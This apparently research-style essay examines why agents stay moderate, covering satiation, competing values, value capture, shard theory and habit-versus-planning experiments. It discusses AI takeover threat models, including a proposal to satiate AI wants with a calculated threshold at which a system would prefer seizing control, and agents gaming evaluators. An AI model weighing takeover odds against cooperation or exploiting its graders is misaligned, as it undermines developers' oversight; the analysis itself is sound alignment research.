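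Agent D restrains her pursuit of money because earning it takes effort. If she inherits $100 million, she no longer has to give up dinners to earn money and only has to decide how to spend it. Suppose $5 million covers all the food, housing and travel she wants. She will spend the other $95 million on whatever else she still wants, perhaps status or political influence. She doesn't have to sacrifice any of her other wants to do this, but it may leave the people she outbids worse off.

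### Making sure of enough

A person who has just eaten may still worry about tomorrow's dinner. Hunger returns every day, so even someone whose appetite has a firm set point can always do more to secure her supply of food, and a longer life would require more of it.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) examines this problem for satisficers, which are agents that settle for a good-enough result. Armstrong imagines one that wants paperclips and has a target of nine. If the target applies to the expected number, the agent is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. Another agent might maximize a utility that stops rising at a certain number of paperclips. It gains nothing from making more, but it still prefers being 91% sure of having that many to being 90% sure. Armstrong says that such an agent would "obsessively count" its paperclips.

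Armstrong's main argument is that an agent with a target for its expected result could reach it by modifying itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected result. The agent's definition doesn't rule this out or specify which of several good-enough plans to choose. A plan to build a second machine that gathers resources without limit might also be good enough.

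One remedy is to have the agent count too many paperclips as just as bad as too few. If it wants the expected number to be between 8 and 11, turning itself into a paperclip maximizer would be a mistake. The body's set points also have upper limits, which may be why people don't want to keep eating without limit. But if the agent wants the actual number to be right, it still has a reason to keep checking.

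The same problem arises for a woman who wants a secure old age and has a 99% chance of it. If security is worth 100 units to her and a dinner with friends is worth 2, raising the chance to 99.9% would add 0.9 units (100 × 0.009). Raising it again to 99.99% would add another 0.09. Going from 99% to certainty would add only 1 unit, less than the dinner.

A person who cares only about security has no reason to stop seeking more of it. She will protect herself against the failure of her bank, then of her currency, then of her country, and each step will seem worthwhile because she gives up nothing she values. There is a limit to how secure she can be, but she will use every resource she can get to move closer to it.

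If she also cares about her friends, she won't give up even one dinner for 0.9 units. A reader who replied to Armstrong argued more generally that a satisficer stops when the next gain no longer exceeds what it must give up, and that it knows what it would lose by becoming a maximizer. She would never give up more than 1 unit of everything else for certainty, as with the bound on U + W discussed earlier.

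This limit holds even if she becomes far more capable. Suppose each tenfold cut in the risk now takes half a unit of effort. She makes the first cut, which is worth 0.9, but declines the second because it is worth only 0.09. If she becomes a hundred times more capable, each cut takes 0.005 units. She then makes three cuts and reaches 99.999% security, but her total effort falls from 0.5 units to 0.015, which leaves her more free time than before.

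The reply is weaker in three situations:

- **The stakes are very high.** If the 1% risk is that her child will die, and she values the child's life at 100,000 units, the first cut is worth 900 units, or 450 dinners. Most parents would pay that and nobody would call them obsessive.
- **Other people bear the cost.** Buying up a region's farmland to secure her own food costs her little if she doesn't care about the people who live there.
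- **Her other wants are already full.** A very rich person whose every other want has satiated has nothing better to do with her spare resources than to make herself safer.

The last case is awkward for the plural-values reading, since the woman's other wants are all satisfied, which leaves resources free for pursuing certainty. Pihlakas similarly warns that an AI system with a strong safety rule might devote the universe's resources to verifying that it is safe. He suggests giving safety checks diminishing returns as well. But the woman's gains already shrink tenfold at every step, and shrinking gains stop her only when she values some other use of the resources.

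### Satiating an AI system

A 2026 proposal for AI developers relies on satiation. Training may leave an AI system with wants that nobody intended, and some of these, such as a wish for a high score on each task, may be easy to satisfy. Developers would satisfy them as long as they didn't catch the system undermining their control.

The proposal compares these wants to hunger. Evolution gave people a strong desire for food that has nothing to do with morality. That desire is harmless in someone who can buy lunch, but the same person would probably lie or steal if she had no other way to eat. On this view, a want is dangerous mainly when cheating is the best way to satisfy it.

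Satiation works only if the easily met want accounts for most of what is wrong with the system's motives. Even if nine tenths of its unwanted motivation is a wish for high scores, guaranteeing those scores would leave the system driven by the other tenth, a long-term wish for power, much as a ruler who feeds citizens set on overthrowing him gives them time to organize. The level that counts as enough also has to stay fixed, and further training might raise it until it is no longer easy to meet. A satisfied system might also become lazy if the wish for a high score was what kept it trying after repeated failures.

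The system must also trust its developers more than its own chances of seizing control. Suppose it would refuse to swap a guaranteed top score for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of getting nothing. It will then cooperate if its chance of a successful takeover is below 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep rewarding it. If it is 95% confident in them, the threshold is about 94%. Today's systems presumably have a far lower chance of taking over, but a much stronger system might exceed the threshold. The proposal includes the caveat that satiation would not make a system safe if it were vastly more powerful than humanity.

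The same calculation applies to people. Hardly anyone with a full stomach could seize a country's grain stores and expect to get away with it. If a woman could, and doing so raised her chance of always having enough to eat from 99% to 99.9%, her desire for food would give her a small reason to do it. She would need some other value to stop her, such as concern for the people who would go hungry.

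## Values that compete with one another

The woman from the introduction could earn more by working weekends, but she would miss dinners with friends, which matter more to her than the extra money. Competing values like these can keep someone balanced even if she would always want more of each thing she values. Whether she would stay balanced after becoming much more capable depends on how quickly each thing loses value to her as she gets more of it, and on which activities become easier.

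### How one value holds back another

Each value counts in favour of some plans and against others. Suppose the woman is choosing between three plans for next year and scores each by how well it serves her wish for money, her friendships and her need for rest.

| Plan | Money | Friends | Rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her present hours | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Add weekend shifts | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
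| Work on an oil rig | 9 | −4 | 1 | 6 |

A woman who wants more money could take a job on an oil rig. It pays far better than her other options, but she would be away for months at a time and lose touch with most of her friends, so she keeps her present hours. She still wants money as much as before, but the plan that earns the most would ruin something else she cares about.

With only three values, losing one can change her choice. If she stopped caring about her friends, the rig would score 10 and the other plans 9 each, so she would choose the rig. One defender of shard theory suggests that human values stay reasonable because thousands of overlapping influences steer each choice, so losing one does little harm. The "Friends" column would then combine many separate things, such as her fondness for particular people, her dislike of eating alone and her pride in being someone who turns up.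 If it had ten equally strong parts and she lost one, the rig's total would rise only from 6 to 6.4, and her present job's would fall only from 14 to 13.5.

The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom. A person who never felt bored might still seek variety because she was curious or wanted new stories to tell. She would have to lose all of these motives before she would replay one experience forever.

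Overlap helps less if the influences all fail together, and a critic of this suggestion pointed out that conditions that make one proxy fail will probably make many fail. For example, a very convincing artificial companion might relieve the woman's loneliness, make her laugh and seem to need her, all at once. Most of the influences in the "Friends" column would then favour a life without friends.

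One value can also outweigh the others if a plan serves it well enough. If the rig paid so well that it scored 18 for money, its total would be 15 and she would take the job. No salary would be high enough if ruining any one value were enough to rule out a plan, but the defender of overlapping influences doubts that values work this way. Mixed motives also don't guarantee varied behaviour. If a majority vote among her values decided how she spent each evening, and the ones that favoured work always had 51% of the votes, she would work every evening.

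### Why several values are not enough

Suppose a woman divides her budget between home comforts and land. Spending x on comforts is worth 2x − x² to her, the formula that agent A applied to money, so she eventually has enough of them. Spending y on land is worth 0.01y, so she values extra land equally however much she already owns. The first bit of money she spends on comforts is worth 200 times as much to her as the same amount spent on land.

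She should spend on comforts until the next unit is worth no more than a unit of land:

- The next unit of comfort is worth 2 − 2x.
- The next unit of land is always worth 0.01.
- Setting them equal gives 2 − 2x = 0.01, so x = 0.995.

Until her budget reaches 0.995, she buys only comforts. Everything beyond that goes on land.

| Budget | Spent on comforts | Spent on land | Value of comforts | Value of land |
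|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 9.005 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 99.005 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At a budget of 0.9, her spending shows no sign that she wants land. At 100, she spends about 99% of her money on it, although her values haven't changed. As resources grow, the value that takes the most resources to satisfy will eventually take up most of them, even if it began as a faint preference.

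Like agent D with her inheritance, she is still moderate, though the people she outbids may be worse off.

The result changes if each additional unit of comforts or land is worth less than the last but always worth something. Suppose comforts are worth ln x and land is worth ln y. The next unit of comforts is then worth 1/x and the next unit of land 1/y, so she makes x and y equal and spends half her budget on each, whether she has 0.9 or 100. If land mattered three times as much as comforts, she would spend three quarters of her budget on it at every level of wealth.

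If the value of extra units fades more slowly for one good than for the other, the other good takes up a shrinking share of her budget as the budget grows, even though she buys more of it. Suppose comforts are still worth ln x but land is worth √y. The next unit of comforts is worth 1/x and the next unit of land is worth 1/(2√y), so she chooses x = 2√y. With a budget of 3, she spends 2 on comforts, or 67%. With a budget of 120, she spends 20, or 17%, and with 10,200 she spends 200, or 2%.

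The number of values a person has matters less than how quickly the benefit of pursuing each one further declines compared with the others. Surveys suggest that happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each extra dollar adds less, but they don't show how quickly the appeal of each thing people buy declines as they get more of it.

### When time is the scarce resource

More money lets the woman buy land without giving up comforts, but her time is still limited, and an evening she spends on one thing can't be spent on another.

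Suppose she divides one unit of free time between friends and building a company. Time x with friends is worth 2x − x². The rest, 1 − x, goes on the company, where each unit of time produces k units of output worth 0.01 each. She therefore maximizes

2x − x² + 0.01k(1 − x)

Setting the slope to zero gives 2 − 2x = 0.01k, so x = 1 − 0.005k. At k = 1, she spends 99.5% of her free time with friends. If she becomes a hundred times more productive, she spends half of it with them, and at k = 200 she never sees them. She values their company as much as before, but she would now give up 200 times as much output for each evening with them.

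This is a loss of moderation in the full sense, caused by a gain in skill that applies to only one of her goals. If she could also enjoy an evening's worth of friendship in a few minutes, seeing her friends would still take little time away from business. Friendship probably can't be sped up, since her friends still live at the usual pace. An inheritance would therefore be safer for her friendships than a sudden talent for business, provided she had no other use for her evenings.

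The result also assumes that output never becomes less valuable to her as the company produces more. If output had diminishing returns for her, as savings did for agent D, greater skill wouldn't reduce her time with friends. If output of k(1 − x) is worth 0.01 ln(k(1 − x)) to her, the next hour at work is worth 0.01/(1 − x) whatever her skill, k, so she splits her time between work and friends as before.

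### How much the hungriest value is worth

A value can take up most of a person's resources without providing much of her satisfaction. This matters in arguments about whether an AI system would try to seize power. A system that got 99% of its available satisfaction from a small amount of resources would need vast resources only for the last 1%, and might not risk much to get them.

Suppose the woman with the comforts and the land has a budget of 1. She could try to seize a budget of 100 or 1,000, but she would be left with nothing if she failed. She would take the gamble if her chance of success were at least the value of what she has now divided by the value of what she could win. The table compares her with someone who cares a hundredth as much about land.

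| Value of a unit of land | Share of a budget of 100 spent on land | Chance of success needed to gamble for 100 | Chance needed to gamble for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 99% | 91% |

Both women would buy almost the same amount of land if they were rich, so their spending alone would not show which of them was more dangerous. The woman in the first row would risk everything for a budget of 100 at slightly better than even odds, while the woman in the second row would want to be about 99% sure of winning.

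This is less reassuring when more land is at stake. For a million units, even the woman who hardly cares about land would accept about a 1 in 100 chance of success, because the tiny value she places on each unit adds up. But if her desire for land has a ceiling, so that all the land in the world is worth at most 0.01 to her, she will want about a 99% chance of success however much land she could gain.

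But if she is certain to succeed and loses nothing by trying, she will take the land for that last 0.01. An agent that needs few resources to be nearly satisfied has only weak reasons to seize more, but it will act on them if it has no reasons not to. It is also a substantial assumption that a mind has any value that calls for unlimited resources, since neither intelligence nor having many values guarantees one.

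### How a simple metric takes over

So far, the woman has known exactly what each of her values is worth. Real people often don't, and a value that is easy to count has an advantage over those that aren't. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes how such a value can take over in people of ordinary power. A person starts with values that are rich or subtle, or that she is still working out. Her surroundings offer an explicit, usually simplified version of one of them. She adopts it without adjusting it to her own life, and it comes to dominate her decisions in that area.

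Nguyen opens with a couple, John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday with one of his relatives. Both wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The Fitbits gave them a clear score for walking, but they had no such score for the opera or their friend's company.

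Using a metric doesn't always lead to value capture. Someone might count her steps to get fitter, ask herself after a few months whether she feels better, and stop if she doesn't. She is still judging the step count by her wider idea of health. It would be value capture if she kept trying to raise her count even though the walking hurt her knees. She might not notice the change, because she could still say she valued health while judging it only by her step count.

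Nguyen says studies have documented value capture well, though it can be hard to separate from ordinary incentives. His main example is research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants compared schools with different missions, such as corporate law or service to a local community, and often had to consider what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most seemed simply to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. But employers also care about rankings, so some of those applicants were sensibly protecting their careers.

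A case involving governments makes incentives a less likely explanation. The United Nations released its ranking of countries by quality of life with a long report explaining that a single number was a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose work Nguyen cites, governments mostly ignored the report and put great effort into climbing the ranking, although a higher place brought no concrete reward.

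Nguyen suggests several reasons why metrics are attractive. People tend to trust information that is easy to process, as numbers are. A score also spares a person the work of deciding between vague and conflicting aims, much as points in a game do, and makes her choices easy to justify to others. She might find it much easier to explain a rise in her step count than to explain why a particular piece of music matters to her.

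### Objections to the case against metrics

Many people want a metric to change their motives. They buy a Fitbit because they expect it to get them off the sofa, and it often does. Nguyen accepts this and doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong. He thinks the harm comes from adopting a standard value that people can't adjust to suit themselves, and consenting to it doesn't make it fit any better.

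Another objection is that all values come from outside the person. Nguyen agrees that people usually get their values from parents, friends and teachers, but says they then adapt them. A friend taught him to enjoy jazz, and he gradually developed tastes of his own. He thinks she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he still liked exactly what she liked.

Nguyen doubts that better metrics would solve the problem. Large institutions need measures that many people can apply in the same way without local knowledge, and this makes the measures poor guides to one person's life. His example is the hide, an old English measure equal to the land needed to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so it reflected much of what land was worth to those who lived on it, but only locals could judge it. Anyone can measure an acre, but it doesn't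 account for the quality of the soil.

In *The Value of Value Capture*, Ridge (2021) responds to an earlier version of Nguyen's argument with a case in which a cruder value improves someone's life. A woman enjoys wine but has a history of binge drinking. Each glass gives her real pleasure and carries only a small risk of relapse, so if she judges each glass separately, she will accept every time. If each glass carried a one-in-a-thousand risk, her chance of relapsing at some point over a thousand glasses would be about 63%. She would do better to believe that she must never drink, and an app that counts her sober days might help her keep believing it.

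Ridge distinguishes values that are inaccurate from values that are harmful to hold. A woman's value "never drink" is inaccurate if an occasional glass would be good for her, but holding it protects her career, her family and her health. If she carefully weighed each choice, she would end up sacrificing most of what she cares about, whereas a rule that overrides the weighing keeps her moderate.

His example limits Nguyen's conclusion but doesn't undermine the example of John and Shelley's holiday. It matters whether a simple value protects a person's other values or replaces them. A rule against drinking removes a threat to the rest of a person's life, but John and Shelley's rule about steps took time from the rest of theirs.

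Value capture poses a difficulty for the plural-values explanation, because it shows that a person can have several values and still neglect most of them, without becoming any more capable. But it doesn't follow that more power would make things worse. If Nguyen is right that John and Shelley still cared about art and friendship, they were bad at getting what they wanted, and they might have gone to the opera if they had thought about it for an hour.

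Nguyen's own experience suggests that people can recover from value capture. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which he says he entered philosophy because he loved questions about the meaning of life. He then became obsessed with publishing in highly ranked journals, began writing work that bored him, and eventually asked himself why he had given up better-paid careers for this. He still had his older values, and he realized something was wrong because he was bored and miserable. More time to reflect could help people act on such feelings, but a person who could modify herself might remove the boredom and keep pursuing the rankings.

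### Language models with more than one need

In *BioBlue* (2025, revised February 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether two language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, could balance several objectives over a long series of choices. Each model did every task 10 times, with 100 steps per trial. At every step, the model received the full history of its choices and rewards and replied with an amount to take.

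The four tasks tested different kinds of restraint:

- **A renewable resource.** The model harvested potatoes, and the more it left in the ground, the more grew back.
- **One need.** The model kept a bodily level near a target while random changes pushed it up or down.
- **Two needs.** The model did the same for two levels that didn't affect each other.
- **Two open-ended goals.** The model divided up to 10 units per step between two goals, each of which paid less as its total grew.

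The models received a separate reward for each objective and no combined score. In the tasks with bodily needs, a model earned one point for each unit it consumed, but when a level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. A model could therefore gain only a brief reward from overconsumption.

Both models mostly succeeded with one need. With two, they often began well but then raised one level far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps. It then consumed more for the second need at nearly every step, even when that level was already too high, and the level ended 227 units above its target. In another trial, its consumption accelerated. At step 99 it consumed 325 units for a need whose level ended the step 10,984 units above target, so it gained 325 points and lost about 110,000.

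The models also tended to abandon one of the two open-ended goals. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its first few harvests fairly evenly, but from step 11 it gave all 10 units to the first goal every time and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Under the paper's reward formula, giving the last 10 units to the neglected goal would have earned nearly seven times as much and reduced a penalty for imbalance. When Pihlakas and Kuriakose told the models that balance was beneficial, performance improved, but some trials still failed in the same way.

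The renewable resource caused milder problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much to get the best long-term yield. GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum but then took too little, often repeating the same short cycle of harvests.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimizer, a system that pushes one quantity without limit at the expense of everything else. The behaviour is similar, but the woman who spent 99% of her budget on land was getting as much as possible of what she valued, while the models were losing out on the rewards they had been given. A stronger optimizer of the same rewards would have stayed balanced.

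Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer only hypotheses about why the models failed. The models may have copied their own recent choices, so that a few large harvests became a pattern. They may also have fallen back on a general habit of maximizing, or on adding up rewards in a way that favours one goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked out the failures by reading through the records and report no overall failure rates, so the paper shows that the slide occurs and what it looks like, but not how often to expect it. Some trials went well from start to finish.

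The experiment is at most indirect evidence about people. The models had a written description of two needs, whereas a hungry person's body makes each plate of food less pleasant than the last. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also report no human players to compare the models with. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an agent will stay balanced because it has several objectives and appears to understand them. A short record can also mislead. An observer who stopped watching after 40 steps would have called GPT-4o mini moderate in the trial that ended 227 units above target.

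The results also do not show how current AI systems would behave. Both models date from 2024, and the 2026 revision adds no newer ones. More capable models might keep track of both needs for all 100 steps, or they might lose track only after that, which a 100-step trial would miss.

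## Motives that act only in certain situations

A woman who checks her savings several times a day at the office may not think about money once during dinner with a friend. According to shard theory, each of her values is active only in certain situations, whereas the previous section treated all of them as counting for or against every plan. If shard theory is right, one reason her wish for money doesn't take over her life may be that it is so often inactive.

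### What it means to value candy

Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, breaks down one simple value, a liking for candy, into rules such as these:

- If she sees candy, she reaches for it.
- If her hunger is above 50, her sugar level is below 6 and the plan she is considering could lead to candy, she makes getting candy a goal and works out how to do it.
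- If she hears the word "candy" and her hunger is above 20, her mouth waters.

The units are arbitrary. A real person would have a few thousand such rules, built up by tens of thousands of rewarding experiences over her life. In Turner's account, valuing candy consists of having these rules.

The rules produce different behaviour at different times of day:

| Situation | Hunger | Sugar level | Result |
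|---|---|---|---|
| At her desk, thinking of a walk past the shop | 60 | 5 | She plans to buy candy on the way |
| At dinner, when a friend mentions candy | 10 | 8 | Nothing happens |
| Leaving the restaurant, past a bowl of candy | 10 | 8 | She takes a piece |

The second and third rules depend on hunger, so she stops acting on them once she is full. The first does not, so she takes candy from the bowl even when she is full. She eats little candy because she rarely walks past a bowl of it. If she became rich and her staff kept a bowl in every room, she would eat far more under the same rules. Motives that depend on the situation restrain her only while her situations stay much the same.

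### Turner's three claims

Turner first claims that such influences on decisions don't have to be perfect. The woman would still value candy if she lost the rule about her mouth watering, or if the rule responded to "sweets" instead of "candy" or took effect at a hunger of 14 instead of 20. Similarly, two students can both care about school even if one is slightly keener on grades and practises test-taking tricks, while the other is keener on learning and forgets a quiz because she is absorbed in a physics book. Both will probably learn a lot and get good grades.

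Replacing candy with flowers in every rule would matter, because she would then eat flowers when she was hungry. It also matters how many situations activate the rules and how often she meets them. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters one particular vacation home with his wife. If he knows this while he is somewhere else, he can avoid the house and try to get rid of the impulse. But good motives can be just as local. Charles Foster, another writer on shard theory, pointed out that an influence that works in one setting may not become active in another where it is needed.

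The second claim is that values guide a person's search for plans rather than being what the search maximizes. The candy rules push her toward certain actions in certain situations. They don't assign a number to each possible future, so "maximize my candy value" has no clear meaning. Someone could search for whatever triggers the rules most strongly, but they would probably find a strange image that her visual system mistakes for candy. She has no wish to look for that image, because she wants candy and looks for ways to get it when she plans.

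Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can choose between two unrealistic changes to his character. He would come to care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard.

At first, both boys might do their homework. But the second boy is looking for the plan his mother would rate highest, and as he gets cleverer, he will find plans that impress her more than homework does, such as forging a glowing letter from his teacher. To keep him working, she would have to judge correctly every plan he could think of. The first boy wants to work hard at school, and forging a letter wouldn't achieve that, so his mother's judgment can be quite fallible without affecting what he does.

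The first boy can still make mistakes. One reader imagined him learning from a popular book that brain surgery can make people more hard-working, and then asking a friend to operate on him. He would be badly overestimating the plan by his own standards. The reply was that he stumbled on this mistake, whereas the second boy goes looking for his mother's mistakes. That difference is real, but it doesn't make the operation any less dangerous for the first boy.

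Turner's third claim is that an agent that can think about its own thinking will try to avoid thoughts that would mislead it about what serves its values. He gives the example of an AI system that wants to make diamonds. It could work on better ways to make them, or it could imagine, in detail, a hostile superintelligence so persuasive that it convinces the system that imagining it is an excellent way to make diamonds. The system can predict that the second line of thought would lead to few diamonds, so it doesn't pursue it. Turner argues that the system thereby avoids the worst of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of a wide search to select options it has overestimated.

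This claim requires that an agent can predict how its own motives will respond, and there is some evidence that people can. In *Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities*, Moran, Keramati and Dolan (2021) periodically let participants in a gambling task decide how much each option would pay. Participants assigned higher rewards to the options they were then more inclined to choose out of habit, so they seem to have planned around their own habits. However, going along with a harmless habit is much easier than recognizing that a line of thought would deceive you before you have followed it.

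### Learned responses and fresh search

When the woman reaches for candy in a bowl, she acts without comparing alternatives. When she works out how to fit the shop into her walk home, she does compare them. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, separates these two ways of finding a good action. In direct optimization, the agent searches for the best option at the moment of choice. In amortized optimization, it acts from responses it has already learned, so most of the work was done during learning. For a situation s, the two methods choose an action like this:

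direct: the action a that maximizes U(s, a), found by searching after s arises

amortized: the action f(s), where f is a rule fitted earlier to many situations and the actions that worked in them

Here U is a score for how good each action would be in that situation. "Amortized" comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large cost over many years. Suppose a taxi driver can either spend ten minutes with a map working out each route, or spend 50 hours learning the city and then choose routes without thinking. The 50 hours are 3,000 minutes, so learning the city saves time overall after 300 trips.

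The two methods also fail in different ways. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power, and it can find moves that nobody has ever played. A program that relies on learned responses may need to train on millions of games, and it plays well only in positions that resemble them. With unlimited computing power, the searching program would find the best possible move, while the program with learned responses would only summarize perfectly the solutions it had learned from.

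Millidge classes shard theory as amortized optimization because it describes agents that repeat and generalize what led to reward in the past. He contrasts these agents with the advanced AI Yudkowsky describes, which he reads as a direct optimizer of unlimited power. Safety depends entirely on the goal given to such an optimizer, but for an agent that works from learned responses it also depends heavily on the experiences it learned from.

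Turner's candy example falls partly on each side. The first and third rules are purely learned responses, but the second starts a search. The woman has learned when to want candy, and she works out how to get it afresh each time. If she became much better at planning, the second rule would apply just as often but lead to more effective plans.

Millidge thinks people use both methods. They act from learned responses when a task is familiar, when they aren't concentrating or when they are doing several things at once. They plan when a task is new and difficult and they have the energy for it. This combination suits a mind with limited computing power, and some of the best game-playing programs use it too. AlphaGo, for example, searched through possible moves, using learned responses to decide which to consider first and to judge the resulting positions.

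### An experiment that separates habit from planning

Psychologists call learned responses of this kind *model-free*, because they don't require a model of how the world works, and they call planning *model-based*. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a game in which the two lead to different choices (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011).

Seventeen participants each played about 200 rounds. In each round, they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol usually led to its own pair of options, but 30% of the time it led to the other symbol's pair. The participants then chose one option from the pair they reached, which either paid money or didn't. Each option's chance of paying drifted slowly, so the participants had to keep learning.

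Suppose a woman chooses left, which usually leads to the green pair. This time it leads to the blue pair, and she wins. She will choose left again if she repeats whatever led to a win. But if she plans, she will choose right, because the blue pair now looks better and right leads to it more reliably.

We can check this with numbers. Say she used to put the chance of winning at 0.5 for both pairs and now puts it at 0.6 for blue:

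- Left is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53.
- Right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

So a planner becomes more likely to switch after a win that followed an unusual transition. The full set of predictions is:

| Result after choosing left | Habit favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Green pair (usual), win | Left | Left |
| Green pair (usual), loss | Right | Right |
| Blue pair (unusual), win | Left | Right |
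| Blue pair (unusual), loss | Right | Left |

The participants showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been the usual one. Fourteen of the 17 showed a clear effect of habit and ten showed a clear effect of planning, including seven who showed both. Daw and colleagues also fitted a model that mixed the two methods, and the median participant's weights were 61% for habit and 39% for planning.

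Brain scans also measured activity in the participants' ventral striatum, a region that responds when rewards are better or worse than expected. Its signals reflected both habit and planning, although on the standard view they should have reflected habit alone. The share of planning in the signals tended to be higher in people who planned more when choosing. These results suggest that habit and planning are less separate in the brain than in the theory.

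The 39% is specific to this game. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original version gave players little incentive to plan, so people might plan more when it matters. A deeper problem is that habit and planning may be hard to tell apart in this game. According to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, some researchers argue that sophisticated habits can look like planning, and others that planning from mistaken beliefs about the game can look like habit. The general conclusion that people's choices mix the past and the future in some way is therefore safer than the exact proportions.

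Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013), in *The Curse of Planning*, tested whether planning takes mental effort. Participants made choices in several steps, and on some trials they also did a second task that strained their working memory. They used both planning and habit when they had no second task, but relied more on habit when they did. The balance between the two shifted from trial to trial as the demands on participants changed, and the time they took to choose reflected how much computation their method needed.

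This fits Millidge's description of people who plan when they have attention to spare. It also gives some support to the weak-optimization reading, because if people fall back on habit because planning is tiring, someone who never tired might plan much more.

In both experiments, though, the players were trying to win money whichever method they used. The experiments show that people can pursue an aim through learned responses, planning or both, but they don't show that the aims themselves switch on and off with the situation, as shard theory claims.

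### Is the contrast only with crude evaluators?

One critic of Turner's argument suggested that it was really aimed at simple, fixed evaluators, such as a formula that scores plans by the number of diamonds they produce. An evaluator that instead compared each plan with a billion graded examples and averaged the results could lose a few examples without much harm, just as a person can lose a few candy rules. An evaluator could also learn over time and give lower scores to plans that seemed underhanded.

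The critic added that Turner's contrast obscures a conflict that remains between an AI system and its programmer, even when there is none inside the system. If the programmer wants the system to make diamonds, it may learn a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. The programmer will then see the system as exploiting a loophole, while by its own standards it has found a clever way to make diamonds.

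The reply narrowed the argument to agents whose main or only aim is to get a high score from the evaluator. Turner had never objected to agents that merely use an evaluator, since people compare plans by how good they sound all the time. After further discussion, the two sides blamed unclear writing for much of their disagreement.

The narrower version still explains some of how people behave. A woman choosing a holiday asks which one sounds best, but she isn't trying to produce the strongest possible feeling that a holiday sounds good. If she were, she might prefer reading brochures to travelling. People sometimes slip from one of these ways of being motivated into the other, as John and Shelley did when they gave up the opera to reach their step counts.

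### Does a good plan need strong selection anyway?

A second critic argued that most plans achieve very little, so something must have selected any plan that achieves something difficult. If a mind selects a plan using values that are slightly wrong, the plan will be very good at achieving the wrong thing. This is true whether the mind compared three plans or a trillion, because we still have to explain where the three plans came from.

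He pointed out that the mother might get a boy who valued challenges that required hard work, rather than the boy she wanted. Such a boy would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, someone who trained an AI system to make diamonds might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, because those thoughts had led to diamonds. Much later, the system might fill the universe with clear quartz.

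Defenders replied that a value can be incomplete without being aimed at the wrong thing. If the diamond-making system lost one rule for adding diamonds to its plans, it would add them a little less often, but it wouldn't start working toward a world without them. They also said Turner was describing how a mind should think once it has its values, which is a separate question from how to give it the right ones.

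Each side is right about a different kind of error. The missing rule is like the woman's lost response to the word "candy", and quartz is like the flowers that replaced candy in all her rules. Shard theory gives a reason to expect the first kind of error to be harmless, but no estimate of how often learning produces the second kind. People can make the second kind too. A man who grew up linking respect with money may pursue money with great skill and never get the respect he wanted.

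### What happens in a new situation

A commenter on Turner's essay imagined the hard-working boy on a tropical island. A pandemic has closed his school, and he lives with a grandmother who bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. He can hear the ocean from his room, and he can put off his recorded lectures indefinitely. He no longer encounters most of the situations that used to activate his work habits, and the habits that protected him from chatty friends don't help him resist cake.

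If he had only learned responses, he might get nothing done until new ones developed. The commenter thought a real boy could do better by telling himself that he wanted to work hard, looking out for new distractions and planning how to avoid each one. To do that, he would need "working hard" as a conscious goal that he could take to the island. The commenter also claimed that mature minds turn all their motives into explicit goals of this kind.

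Another reader replied that something in the boy must still cause him to adopt the goal and keep it in mind. According to shard theory, learned responses do this, so making the goal explicit doesn't free him from them. The reader compared this to a person who notices that she flees from spiders, concludes that she wants to avoid them and starts staying away from places where they might live. On this view, an old motive has simply spread to more situations.

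The commenter accepted the description but said the speed was different. A motive that spreads through reward needs several unpleasant encounters with spiders, while a person who works out what the motive is for can apply it immediately in places she has never been.

The reply explains where the boy's conscious goal comes from, but the commenter's point about speed matters more for moderation. Once a person can bring a motive into any situation by thinking about it, the situation no longer limits that motive. The woman who forgets about money at dinner could decide that she wants to get rich in life, and then spend the dinner wondering whether her friend might invest in her company. She could also decide that she wants friendship, and think about her friends while she works.

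### A network with two goals in a maze

An early study of a trained AI system gives some evidence that goals can depend on the situation. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. Turner supervised the project, so it came from people sympathetic to shard theory. The network was small, with 3.5 million adjustable numbers. It was trained by reinforcement learning and had no built-in planner.

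During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze, so the network could earn its reward by going to either the cheese or the corner. When researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

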